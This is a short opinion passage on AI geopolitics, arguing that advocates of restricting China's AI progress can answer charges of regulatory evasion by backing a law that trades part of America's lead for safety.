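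Openness has not ended the suspicion either. The earlier complaint was about quiet influence, but Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that Silicon Valley loudly promotes an existential contest with China to shield itself from regulation. Supporters of slowing China have no good reply if they say only that America must stay ahead. They can reply by saying how many months of the lead American companies should give up for safety and backing a law that requires it, since that is the kind of regulation the story about China supposedly exists to prevent. They would probably lose some allies in Washington, but allies who would leave over this were unlikely to vote for using the lead for safety anyway.
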